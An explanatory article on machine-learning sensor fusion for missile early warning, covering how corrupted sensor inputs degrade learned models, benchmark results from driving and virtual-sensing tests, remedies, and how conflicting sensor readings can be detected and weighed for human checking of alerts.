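# Machine-learning sensor fusion in early warning: corrupted inputs, reported confidence and human checking of alerts

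## What does a sensor-fusion warning system do, and where does machine learning enter?

An early-warning system monitors for a dangerous event, such as a missile launch, an earthquake or a failing pump in a power station, and alerts people while they still have time to act. Such systems usually have many sensors, since every sensor has blind spots. Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate or classification. For decades engineers wrote the rules for combining them by hand, but increasingly they use machine learning. They collect recorded examples labelled with the correct answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers.

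An error would do the most harm in missile warning. An intercontinental missile may leave the country under attack as little as 15 to 30 minutes, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a report on US nuclear command and control for the Federation of American Scientists. A submarine-launched missile may leave only minutes. In that time, officers have to judge whether the warning is real, and a president may have to choose whether to answer with nuclear weapons.

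### From a hot spot to an alert

When a missile rises from a silo, its exhaust is hot enough for a satellite with an infrared sensor, which measures heat radiation, to detect it from orbit. The main US satellites for this job form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which Hays expects to supply the first indication of an attack. The sensor records the exhaust as a small bright spot in an image that may also contain sunlit cloud, forest fires and gas flares. Signal-processing software subtracts the expected background and scores each remaining spot by how far it stands out.

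The software then needs a threshold, a preset level above which a score counts as a detection. If $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold, two error rates follow:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{no launch}), \qquad P(\text{miss}) = P(s < \tau \mid \text{launch}).$$

A false alarm is an alert issued when no real event is occurring, and a miss is a real event that triggers no alert. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, engineers need better sensors or better processing, and the main argument for machine learning is that it offers better processing.

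A single detection proves little, so the software links detections from successive images into a track, the path of one presumed object. The track helps distinguish a missile, which climbs and accelerates, from a fire, which stays in place. One satellite can measure only the direction to the object, but adding a second satellite's view from another angle fixes the position.

Some minutes later, usually after the engine has burned out and the bright spot has gone, the missile comes over the horizon of a ground radar. The United States has large warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that cover the polar routes. The radar sends out radio pulses and measures the distance to an object from the delay of the echo. Infrared and radar are different modalities, or kinds of sensing, and rely on different physics, so a reflection that causes a false detection in an infrared sensor may not affect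 a radar. The radar has its own false candidates, such as satellites and debris.

Fusion software can extend the infrared track forward along a ballistic path and check whether any radar track lies where the missile should be. If one does, the software joins the two tracks, and a classifier assigns the joined track to a category, such as missile, space rocket or satellite. The operator's screen may show only the combined result, for example "missile, 94%".

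*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the last steps in the US warning chain. The system automatically generates an alert when processed data exceed preset limits, for example when they show a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where officials compare it with other sources before they escalate it. The US military keeps the chain's algorithms secret, but textbooks cover the general engineering of detection and tracking.

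### Where the data meet

Engineers have a choice about where along this chain to combine the sensors, and the choice settles what a person can examine afterwards.

A fusion system can combine raw data from its sensors. Infrared images and radar echoes differ in units, timing and viewpoint, so software has to align them before one model processes them together. In principle this loses the least information, but it produces no separate infrared or radar judgement. An analyst who doubts the result can go back to the recordings, if the system kept them, but would have only minutes to make a separate judgement from them.

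Much current machine-learning research combines learned features instead. Each sensor has its own network, which compresses the readings into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and another network merges the lists and produces the verdict. The networks are trained to produce numbers that help get the verdict right, and most of these numbers don't correspond to anything an analyst could name. The analyst can rerun the model with the radar input blanked out to see how much the verdict changes. This is informative, but the test isn't independent of the model.

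The third option is to let each sensor's chain reach its own decision and combine only the decisions. A screen can then show "infrared: launch; radar: no object", and a person can see at once that the two conflict. But this method loses evidence that is too weak for either chain to report alone. Suppose a faint infrared track is five times as likely to appear when there is a launch as when there is none, the same is true of a faint radar track, and each chain reports only evidence of ten to one or better. Neither chain would report its track, even though the two tracks together amount to 25 to one if the sensors' errors are independent.

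In the US, Saltini and colleagues write, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The requirement that the two use different physics is called dual phenomenology. Officers can apply such a rule only if they can see each system's detection separately. A model that merges infrared and radar features internally and outputs one percentage does not let them do this, unless its designers keep the separate detection chains running alongside it.

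### A filter and a network

The classic hand-built tool for tracking is the Kalman filter, a statistical method from around 1960. It alternates between predicting where the object should be and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. For a single quantity the correction is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2},$$

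where $\sigma_p$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\sigma_m$ that of the sensor. The difference in brackets is the residual: what the sensor reports minus what the system's estimate implies it should report.

If a missile's predicted altitude is 100 km, give or take 2 km, and a radar accurate to 1 km measures 103 km, then $K$ is 4/5, the residual is 3 km, and the new estimate is 102.4 km with an uncertainty of about 0.9 km. Engineers usually add a gate that rejects readings with implausibly large residuals. A common gate of three standard deviations would be about 6.7 km here, so the filter would discard a reading of 115 km. An engineer can trace each of these numbers and explain why the estimate changed.

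The filter's estimate and its reported uncertainty are reliable only if its assumptions hold. If the radar has a fault that adds 3 km to every altitude, the filter in this example, which involves no machine learning, still gives the radar reading 80% of the weight and reports the same 0.9 km of uncertainty as before.

A trained network has no such line-by-line account. It passes its inputs, say brightness over time, speed and altitude, through layers of weighted sums, and ends with a score $a_i$ for each category. A standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

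$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The "94%" on the screen may be just the largest $p_i$. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, so that the correct category receives a high $p_i$ on the recorded examples. This lets the network pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down. But no single weight represents the radar's accuracy, so an engineer cannot look up how much the model relied on the radar or correct that reliance by hand.

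A system can combine hand-designed and learned methods. For example, a Kalman filter may form the tracks and a neural network may classify them, so only the classification step is opaque. Saying that a system uses machine learning is therefore not very informative without specifying which step uses it.

### What is in service, and what is on order

Nuclear warning has long used automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that militaries had used rule-based systems, which follow if-then rules written by human experts, in nuclear operations for decades. They thought it unlikely that risk-averse bureaucracies would lead in adopting deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, because attackers can craft inputs that such networks misclassify with high confidence. As of November 2026, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*,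 an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still describes warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat.

The best-documented step towards machine learning concerns satellite tracks before any fusion with radar. In January 2024 the trade publication C4ISRNET reported that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the US Space Force, for expected use with SBIRS. The company trains the software on real-world data. The software compares each object with profiles of speed, shape and altitude, and marks tracks that do not look like missiles. The operator still sees those tracks and makes the decision.

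Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports some 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. If the 80% reduction applies to these false alarms, the software would leave about 240 false tracks per launch, and more than 99% of the remaining tracks would still be false. Reim does not report how many real missiles the software would mark as false, which matters as much; Northrop's stated aim is none. Operators still see the marked tracks, so the software saves labour only to the extent that they check those tracks less closely, which could lead them to miss a real missile that was wrongly marked. Reim reported that operational use was scheduled to start in 2025, but this does not confirm that it did.

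In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, made a much broader request. In its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU invites companies to propose software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The alerts must carry confidence scores, and data must reach the display within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. DIU wants the alerts to support three ways of working: an analyst in the loop, whose judgement is part of each decision; a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in; and fully automated workflows, in which the output feeds command-and-control software directly.

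DIU also requires transparent reasoning and data provenance, the record of which sensor produced a reading and what happened to it afterwards. An analyst would need both to check an alert. Other parts of the solicitation could make checking harder. DIU asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects "in degraded data environments", although degraded data ought, other things equal, to lower confidence. It also counts automated retraining in operational use as an advantage, which would mean that the model in use may differ from the one evaluators examined. The solicitation seeks a prototype, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy rather than what it has, and it does not mention nuclear attack warning by name.

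US Strategic Command operates the country's nuclear forces. In March 2025 its commander at the time, General Anthony J. Cotton, promised a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", in a passage that Hays quotes, and keep AI subordinate to human authority (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He also spoke of opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The word "gap" suggests that this adoption was still a plan.

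Saltini and colleagues go further and judge it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is a set of agreements between AI companies and US nuclear laboratories, but these concern research and the evaluation of language models, which are different tasks from classifying an infrared track. The primer acknowledges that it draws inferences from incomplete evidence because so much is secret. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* is more cautious and expects integration over the next decade.

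Certification may slow the adoption of machine learning in fusion. SBIRS has passed a formal process meant to ensure that it performs exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays asks how anyone could give the same assurance once fusion uses learned models. He treats AI-driven fusion across many radars and satellites as a feature of future architectures. The certification rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a trained network could pass.

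Even less evidence is available on systems outside the United States. Researchers in China publish work on recognising missiles from fused sensor data, and Saltini and colleagues argue that China can deploy new technology quickly because it has less Cold War hardware to refit. But a published algorithm only shows what its designers can do with their own test data, not what software Chinese warning centres use.

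### The case for using it

Proponents of machine learning point first to the volume of data. Space Force personnel handle thousands of potential missile incidents a month, and better satellites add to the load. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET. The load could also be uneven. DIU gives a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly two hundred times as much. Such a burst might well come during a crisis, when a human team has the least spare capacity. DIU also says that existing tools have trouble separating objects that fly close together and keeping their models of threats current.

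Another argument for machine learning is speed. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* want AI to shorten decision cycles, with humans in or at least on the loop. Hays argues that clearer, earlier warning data would leave time for a longer conference among more decision-makers.

The argument is strong for missile defence, where a crew may have seconds to assign an interceptor, but weaker for the decision whether to retaliate. In the intercontinental case, cutting the display delay from five seconds to two saves three seconds out of at least 900. People spend most of that time establishing whether to believe the alert, and software shortens this step only if it makes the alert easier to believe for good reasons.

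Fewer false tracks would improve safety, since any false track could be passed up the chain as a false alarm. Agahi adds that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Agahi also notes that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is an attack, which depends on political and military context that the system may lack.

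### Why the measurements come from other fields

None of these claims is backed by a published test. Militaries do not publish the error rates of their warning systems, and a vendor gives its "80%" figure without the supporting data. Even classified records contain no data from a large nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever recorded one, so developers must train and test on missile trials, space launches, regional wars and simulation.

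Researchers in other fields can measure sensor-fusion errors that missile-warning researchers cannot. Those working on self-driving cars have public recordings in which cameras, radar and laser scanners cover the same street, so they can deliberately corrupt one sensor's data and count the resulting errors. Their networks often merge learned features, as a missile-warning network might, but missile launches are much rarer than cars and pedestrians. Industrial plants have records of stuck and drifting sensors, but their processes are far more repetitive than a military crisis.

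Earthquake warning is closer to missile warning in that its systems issue real alerts within seconds, and seismologists soon know whether the ground shook, so they can count false alarms and misses. But nobody fakes an earthquake to provoke a response. The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably the closest match. It combines seismic, underwater-sound, airborne-sound and radioactivity sensors to look for very rare events that a government may want to hide, and human analysts review what the software finds. Those analysts have hours or days for a check that a missile-warning crew must finish in minutes.

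## What happens to a learned fusion model when a sensor goes wrong?

Sensors fail in a fairly small number of ways, and engineers in different industries list much the same ones. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) turns that list into ten formulas that a program can use to add faults of any strength to recorded data.

In the table below, $x_t$ is the correct reading at step $t$ of a window of $T$ steps, numbered from 0. Each sensor's readings are rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Severity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and $k$ is 3, so a bias at full severity shifts every reading by three standard deviations. The last column gives the factor by which each fault multiplied the prediction error, averaged over the models and datasets in the benchmark described later.

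| Fault | Corrupted reading | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Soft saturation | as hard saturation, but 40% of the excess gets through | 1.07 |
| Hard saturation | $x_t$ cut off at $\pm h$, with $h = (1-s)k$ | 1.13 |
| Outliers | $x_t + \delta_t$ with probability $0.3s$, $\delta_t$ uniform between $-k$ and $k$ | 1.19 |
| Growing scale error | $x_t\,(1 + s(k-1)\,t/(T-1))$ | 1.29 |
| Accelerating drift | $x_t + sk\,(t/(T-1))^2$ | 1.45 |
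| Scaling | $x_t\,(1 + s(k-1))$ | 1.46 |
| Noise | $x_t + \varepsilon_t$, $\varepsilon_t$ normal with standard deviation $sk$ | 1.55 |
| Linear drift | $x_t + sk\,t/(T-1)$ | 1.55 |
| Bias | $x_t + sk$ | 1.81 |
| Stuck-at | $sk$, whatever the true value | 1.92 |

Saturation looks mild partly because it changes only readings beyond $\pm h$, and at moderate severity most readings lie inside that range. The order also depends on the choice of $k$, so it isn't a general ranking of how dangerous these faults are.

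Sensors can also drop out, run late or lose alignment with one another. When a sensor drops out, no reading arrives and the software has to substitute a value, often zero or the last reading. If a reading arrives $d$ steps late, the software treats $x_{t-d}$ as $x_t$. For a missile travelling at 7 km a second, a one-second delay puts the track 7 km out of place. Deliberate replay of old data is harder to deal with than a slow link. When sensors are misaligned, each one measures correctly in its own frame of reference, but the software wrongly converts a position $p$ to $Rp + b$, where $R$ is an unwanted rotation and $b$ an unwanted shift. A pointing error of a tenth of a degree displaces an object 3,000 km away by about 5 km.

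A sensor can also freeze at a plausible value. In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) simulate a GPS receiver that keeps repeating its first position. Their model uses a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and GPS to choose which of 64 radio beams a base station should point at a moving vehicle. Of the partial GPS faults they tested, freezing did the most damage to the model trained only on clean data.

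### Why a bad reading can be worse than none

Software can easily detect that a sensor has gone silent and switch to a procedure for the sensors that remain. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) study what they call corrupted-but-present inputs. The content of these inputs is degraded, but the data arrive on time, in the right format and with valid calibration, so nothing about their form would trigger the switch.

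If the missile-tracking filter described earlier has a prediction of 100 km that is exactly right and the radar drops out, the filter keeps that estimate and its uncertainty of 2 km. If the radar instead has the 3 km bias, the estimate gets worse while the stated uncertainty shrinks to 0.9 km, and the gate accepts the reading because the residual is too small.

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* that removing a source never makes the combined estimate more certain, provided the sources have normally distributed errors and the weights on the remaining sources stay fixed. So a missing sensor automatically widens the reported uncertainty, but a sensor that gives wrong readings widens it only if something lowers that sensor's weight.

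Driving data suggest that the harm can be large. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) test BEVFusion, a well-known network that merges camera and lidar features in a top-down map. On a detection score from 0 to 1, it reaches 0.703 with both sensors clean and 0.536 with lidar alone. Under a severe corruption labelled "camera fog", with both sensors still feeding the network, it falls to 0.345. If that fog left the lidar data untouched, as the label suggests, the network would have done better without the camera. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same failure as recurring in the labelling of three-dimensional scenes, with drops of 5 to 16 percentage points for leading fusion models.

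But a corrupted reading can be better than none. In Brandt and colleagues' tests, saturation usually did less damage than replacing the whole channel with its average. A system that discarded every faulty sensor would throw away useful evidence.

### The MuViS-C benchmark

Those tests form a benchmark called MuViS-C, the broadest measurement so far of how learned models respond to faulty sensors. It covers virtual sensing, a form of sensor fusion in which a model uses readings that are easy to get to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. The output is a number instead of a category.

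The nine datasets cover air pollution in Beijing (two), battery charge, heart rate from a wristband, a simulated chemical plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of racing cars (three). Each has 6 to 33 sensor channels. Brandt and colleagues train six kinds of model on each dataset. Two, XGBoost and CatBoost, build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other four, ModernTCN, xLSTM-Mixer, PatchTSMixer and TST, are neural networks with different designs. TST is a transformer, the same general type of network that language models use.

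The test program then corrupts one channel at a time and leaves the others clean. It runs through every channel, all ten faults and 20 severities, which for the chemical plant means 6,600 corrupted versions of the test data. Let $E_{d,c,s}$ be the model's root-mean-square error under fault $d$ in channel $c$ at severity $s$. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages this error over all the combinations, and the relative version (rPC) divides it by the error on clean data:

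$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d,c,s} E_{d,c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{E_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations. The remaining measure looks for the worst case. It compares the model with a naive predictor that ignores every sensor and always answers with the average of the training data, and finds the lowest severity at which any single fault makes the model no better than that:

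$$s_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\, s : E_{d,c,s} \ge E_{\text{naive}} \text{ for some } d \text{ and } c \,\}.$$

The table gives averages over the nine datasets. In the two columns for absolute error, a model that was best on every dataset would score 1.0. The last three rows are versions of TST with protective training, discussed below.

| Model | Error on clean data | Error under faults (mPC) | Ratio of the two (rPC) | Ratio with the channel set to its average |
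|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 | 2.07 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| TST, sensors hidden in training | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| TST, trained to restore corrupted data | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.21 |

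ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, with the best results on six of the nine datasets, but it lost the most accuracy when a sensor failed. One faulty channel doubled its error on average, and on the battery data the error grew ninefold.

The decision trees were more robust than any unprotected neural network, probably because a tree only checks whether a reading is above or below a threshold. Once a reading is above every threshold, raising it further has no effect on the tree's output. In a neural network, a larger input can keep changing the output.

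A low ratio can also mislead when a model's clean error was already high, as PatchTSMixer's was. On the chemical-plant data, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their clean error, but XGBoost's clean error there was still about 76% of the naive predictor's, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Average error also understates the worst cases. On tyre temperature, XGBoost's average error rose by only 19%, yet some fault in some channel made it no better than the naive predictor at a severity of 0.05, the lowest in the test. The cause was more likely a stuck-at fault than a tiny bias, because a stuck-at fault wipes out the whole channel even at the lowest severity, and the model probably couldn't do without one of its 11 channels. Every model fell to the naive predictor's level at some severity on at least one dataset. xLSTM-Mixer did best among the unprotected models and never fell that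 far on one of the air-pollution datasets or on heart rate, though the differences between models on this measure weren't statistically significant.

### Snow, thin lidar and a missing camera

Driving benchmarks are closer to missile warning in one respect, because the model has to decide whether an object is there and what it is. KITTI-C applies 20 corruptions at five severities to recordings from a car with a camera and a lidar. Its score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cars and false detections. Thai and colleagues tested a detector called Focals Conv-F on the whole set, with and without a repair method discussed below.

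| Condition | Focals Conv-F | With feature repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Reduced lidar density | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Strong sunlight | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 20 corruptions | 73.7 | 77.0 |

Thinning out the lidar points lowers the detector's score by less than one point, but snow lowers it by 51, probably in part because snow degrades the camera and the lidar together, so neither can make up for the other. This difference is not visible in the average score of 73.7. The collapse is not inevitable, since a separately trained system, RoboFusion-L, scores 85.3 in the same simulated snow.

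A fusion model that withstands one sensor fault may not withstand another. MoME, a network trained to withstand sensor failures, still scores 42.4 after losing its lidar completely, down from 71.2, but it scores only 10.8 under crosstalk, which is interference between lidar units. Crosstalk barely affects Focals Conv-F, though that model was tested on a different driving dataset.

Removing a sensor altogether shows how much a network depends on it. Essl and colleagues report these mean average precisions, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

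| Available sensors | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.642 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Camera only | 0.011 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

BEVFusion finds almost nothing without lidar because it never learned to work from camera images alone. The images contain usable evidence, since UniBEV reaches 0.35 from them.

### Why training favours one sensor

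This dependence is a common result of ordinary training. Suppose a network adds a lidar score $a$ to a camera score $b$ and converts the sum into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(a+b)})$ that a car is present. Let $y$ be 1 if there really is a car and 0 if not. With the standard training loss $L$, the correction that each branch of the network receives is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y.$$

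At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so both branches receive a correction of size 0.5. If the lidar branch learns quickly and brings $p$ to 0.99 for real cars, the correction to both branches shrinks to 0.01, a fiftieth of its initial size, even though the camera branch has learned little.

*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) hypothesizes that networks trained on several modalities generally come to rely on the one they can learn from fastest. *Modality Competition* (2022) explains this mathematically for networks that merge their sensors late. It proposes that competition between modalities is why a jointly trained network sometimes does worse than the best single-modality network. *SiMO* (2026) reports this for a camera and a lidar, and attributes it to lidar measuring three-dimensional shape directly while a camera network has to infer it.

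*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) found some competition between modalities in every setting it examined, but concluded that a network need not end up with a dominant one. It also found no correlation between how much information a modality carries and how strongly it competes, so a network may rely on a sensor that is neither the most informative nor the most dependable. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) points out that this can make the system brittle when that sensor fails.

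Tests on clean data won't reveal the problem, because the favoured sensor is working. Hosseini and colleagues measure reliance directly. They blank out sensor $m$ and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls:

$$\Delta p^{(m)} = p_{\text{true}}(\text{all sensors}) - p_{\text{true}}(\text{sensor } m \text{ blanked}).$$

The unprotected model relied too heavily on GPS. Requiring each sensor's branch to also predict the answer on its own shifted the reliance towards the camera. The drops in performance became small and fairly even only when training included missing or degraded sensors. For missile warning, the same measurement would show whether a model that nominally fuses infrared and radar is in practice an infrared classifier.

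### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to hide sensors at random during training, so that the network must learn from the rest. This works well for the fault it imitates, a missing sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) hides sensors with a probability of 15% and keeps 85% of its mean average precision without the camera and 67% without the lidar. Essl and colleagues train their SB-BEVFusion network on every combination of sensors, which explains its better results with one sensor missing. Its composite score on clean data falls only from 0.703 to 0.697.

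The method is much less dependable against corrupted data unless something else detects the fault. In MuViS-C, hiding sensors lowered TST's error ratio from 1.72 to 1.48, but only because the clean error rose by 27%. The absolute error under faults was about 10% higher than without the protection. If something else detects the faulty channel and replaces its data with the channel's average, the error rises by just 3%, compared with 72% for ordinary TST.

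In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in HIMap, a network that draws road maps from camera and lidar data. Hiding sensors during training raised the share of its clean accuracy that it kept after a camera crash from 63% to 87%, but lowered the share it kept under spatial misalignment from 77% to 72%. Learning to work with either sensor alone evidently doesn't teach a network what to do when the two give different positions for the same object.

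Developers can also train on corrupted data. Hosseini and colleagues keep half of their training samples clean and simulate degraded sensors, missing sensors or both in the rest. This doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data. With the lidar missing and the camera blurred, the model's first choice is correct 32 percentage points more often than that of a version without this training. The model also does better under blur, lidar thinning and GPS drift harsher than any in its training. However, the training had included milder forms of these faults, and the test used a single block of 100 consecutive samples.

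The corresponding remedy in MuViS-C trains the network first to restore artificially corrupted channels and then to perform the actual task. This reduced TST's error under faults by 11% but raised its error on clean data by about 20%.

Adversarial training goes a step further and searches for the most harmful small change to each input. The training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right],$$

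where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ may change each reading by at most $\epsilon$. It gave the lowest error ratio in MuViS-C, 1.25, but also raised the clean error by a third. On heart rate it nearly doubled it. In absolute terms the error under faults fell by only 3%, and both unprotected tree models still did better than any protected version of TST.

Thai and colleagues leave the trained detector unchanged and insert small correction modules just before the camera and lidar features merge. The modules initially change nothing, then learn from corrupted examples which adjustments improve detection. This repair, the one in the KITTI-C table, recovers 20 points in both snow and rain without lowering clean accuracy. It adds 3.5 milliseconds to a 43.5-millisecond computation. Repairing the camera features alone gives almost the whole gain in snow, so much of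 the damage there must have come through the camera. Even so, the repaired detector remains more than 30 points below its clean score. On MoME, the repair lowers clean accuracy by half a point, and when the lidar disappears completely, leaving no lidar features to correct, the repaired detector does slightly worse than the unrepaired one (42.1 against 42.4).

Reliability weighting tries to reduce the influence of a bad sensor while it is still reporting. Palo and colleagues give each sensor $m$ a weight $r_m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its precision, the inverse of its variance:

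$$\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_m \frac{r_m}{\sigma_m^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the uncertainty of the fused estimate and $\sigma_0$ is that of the starting assumption. In the altitude example, giving the biased radar a weight of 0.25 would give an estimate of 101.5 km instead of 102.4 km and widen the uncertainty from 0.9 to 1.4 km. This is the right behaviour, provided the weight falls when the radar goes wrong.

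A small network computes each sensor's weight from that sensor's own features, which may be corrupted. The network learns only from whether the final prediction was right. Since only the product of weight and precision affects that prediction, training doesn't force the weight to track the sensor's quality. When Palo and colleagues tried unfamiliar corruptions on two hospital prediction tasks, the weights responded differently for different data sources, and the method failed under severe degradation. *Perception Beyond the Visible* reports a better result for a camera-lidar system that estimates uncertainty from how far the sensors' internal representations diverge. Its performance fell by 1.2 percentage points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor. Divergence can show that two sensors conflict, but it can't by itself show which one is wrong.

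### From cars and pumps to missiles

The most important gap in these tests is correlated faults. MuViS-C corrupts one channel and leaves the model up to 32 clean ones with which to compensate, a limitation that Brandt and colleagues acknowledge. In a warning system, a wrong clock signal or a defective update to shared software could corrupt data from several sensors at once.

Hao and colleagues test some combined faults. MapTR, another road-mapping network, keeps 79% of its accuracy after a camera crash and 85% under lidar crosstalk. With both faults it keeps 58%, less than the 67% expected if the two losses simply multiplied. In snow it keeps 20%, and their full set of remedies raises that only to 24%.

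The scores are also a poor guide to false alarms, because real launches are rare. Suppose a system examines a million harmless tracks a year and a fault raises its false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in 100,000. The crew would face ten false alarms a year instead of one, but accuracy on those tracks would fall only from 99.9999% to 99.999%, a change too small to show in the rounded figures of any table above. None of these benchmarks measures how often a broken sensor produces a convincing object where there is nothing. They also mostly don't measure whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, which matters a great deal to someone who sees a confidence of 94% on a screen.

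The numbers from these tests also don't transfer to missile warning. None of the tests uses an infrared satellite or a warning radar, and the rankings change between datasets even within MuViS-C, where ModernTCN had the lowest error under faults on heart rate and the highest on tyre temperature. Finding out which design suits missile warning will require testing on missile-warning data.

The argument about shrinking corrections applies to infrared and radar as much as to cameras and lidar, and a biased input can make an estimate both wrong and overconfident in any field. A warning system's exposure depends on where it uses learning. A fault confined to the radar can distort the infrared result if one network merges features from both sensors, but not if the sensors keep separate detection chains.

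Northrop's software for marking false infrared tracks uses quantities such as speed and altitude, so its inputs resemble the numerical channels of MuViS-C more than the images in driving data. A biased altitude estimate could put a real missile's track outside the stored profile, and the software would then mark it as false. No public source gives the size of the bias needed for this to happen.

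## What should a fusion system do when its sensors disagree?

When a sensor goes wrong, the first sign is often that its readings stop matching another sensor's. A fusion system can act on this mismatch, but the standard way of combining measurements averages it away.

Suppose a radar and a pair of infrared satellites both measure a missile's altitude. The radar's errors have a variance of 1 (a typical error of 1 km), and the satellites' errors have a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 km). Inverse-variance weighting gives each sensor a weight proportional to one over its variance:

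$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2, \qquad \sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} = 0.8.$$

If the sensors' errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average weights each reading in inverse proportion to its error variance. The Kalman filter's correction step does the same calculation, with the filter's prediction in place of one sensor.

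Now suppose a fault adds 5 km to every radar reading. If the true altitude is 100 km and random noise is negligible, the radar reads 105 km, the satellites read 100 km, and the fused estimate is 104 km. The reported variance is still 0.8, because its formula uses the sensors' assumed variances, not their readings. The screen would show 104 km, give or take 0.9 km, when the actual error is 4 km.

### Detecting the conflict

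A consistency test does use the readings. The difference between two healthy sensors should vary around zero with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the test divides the squared difference by 5:

$$T = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2} = \frac{25}{5} = 5.$$

With normally distributed errors, healthy sensors exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 5 counts as a conflict.

In practice, noise can partly hide the bias. For a single pair of readings, $T$ would exceed 3.84 about 61% of the time with a 5 km bias, but only about 27% with the 3 km bias from the earlier radar example. The test also produces false conflicts, about three a minute on healthy sensors if it runs once a second. Averaging the difference over several readings helps because it reduces the noise without reducing a constant bias. Over ten readings with independent errors, the 5 km bias gives a $T$ of about 50, so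 engineers can set a much higher threshold and still detect the bias.

But the test can't show which sensor is at fault. If the true altitude is 105 km and the satellites read 5 km too low, $T$ is again 5 and the fused estimate is again 104 km, though it is now wrong by only 1 km. The radar has the smaller variance, but that describes its random errors when it works, not how often it breaks. Identifying the faulty sensor takes information from outside the two readings, such as a recent calibration record.

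### What a third sensor adds

Suppose a third sensor, also with a variance of 4, reads 100 km. The two non-radar sensors now agree with each other but not with the radar, so the radar is suspect. Inverse-variance weighting alone would still give 103.3 km, because the radar keeps two-thirds of the weight, while the median of the three readings is 100 km.

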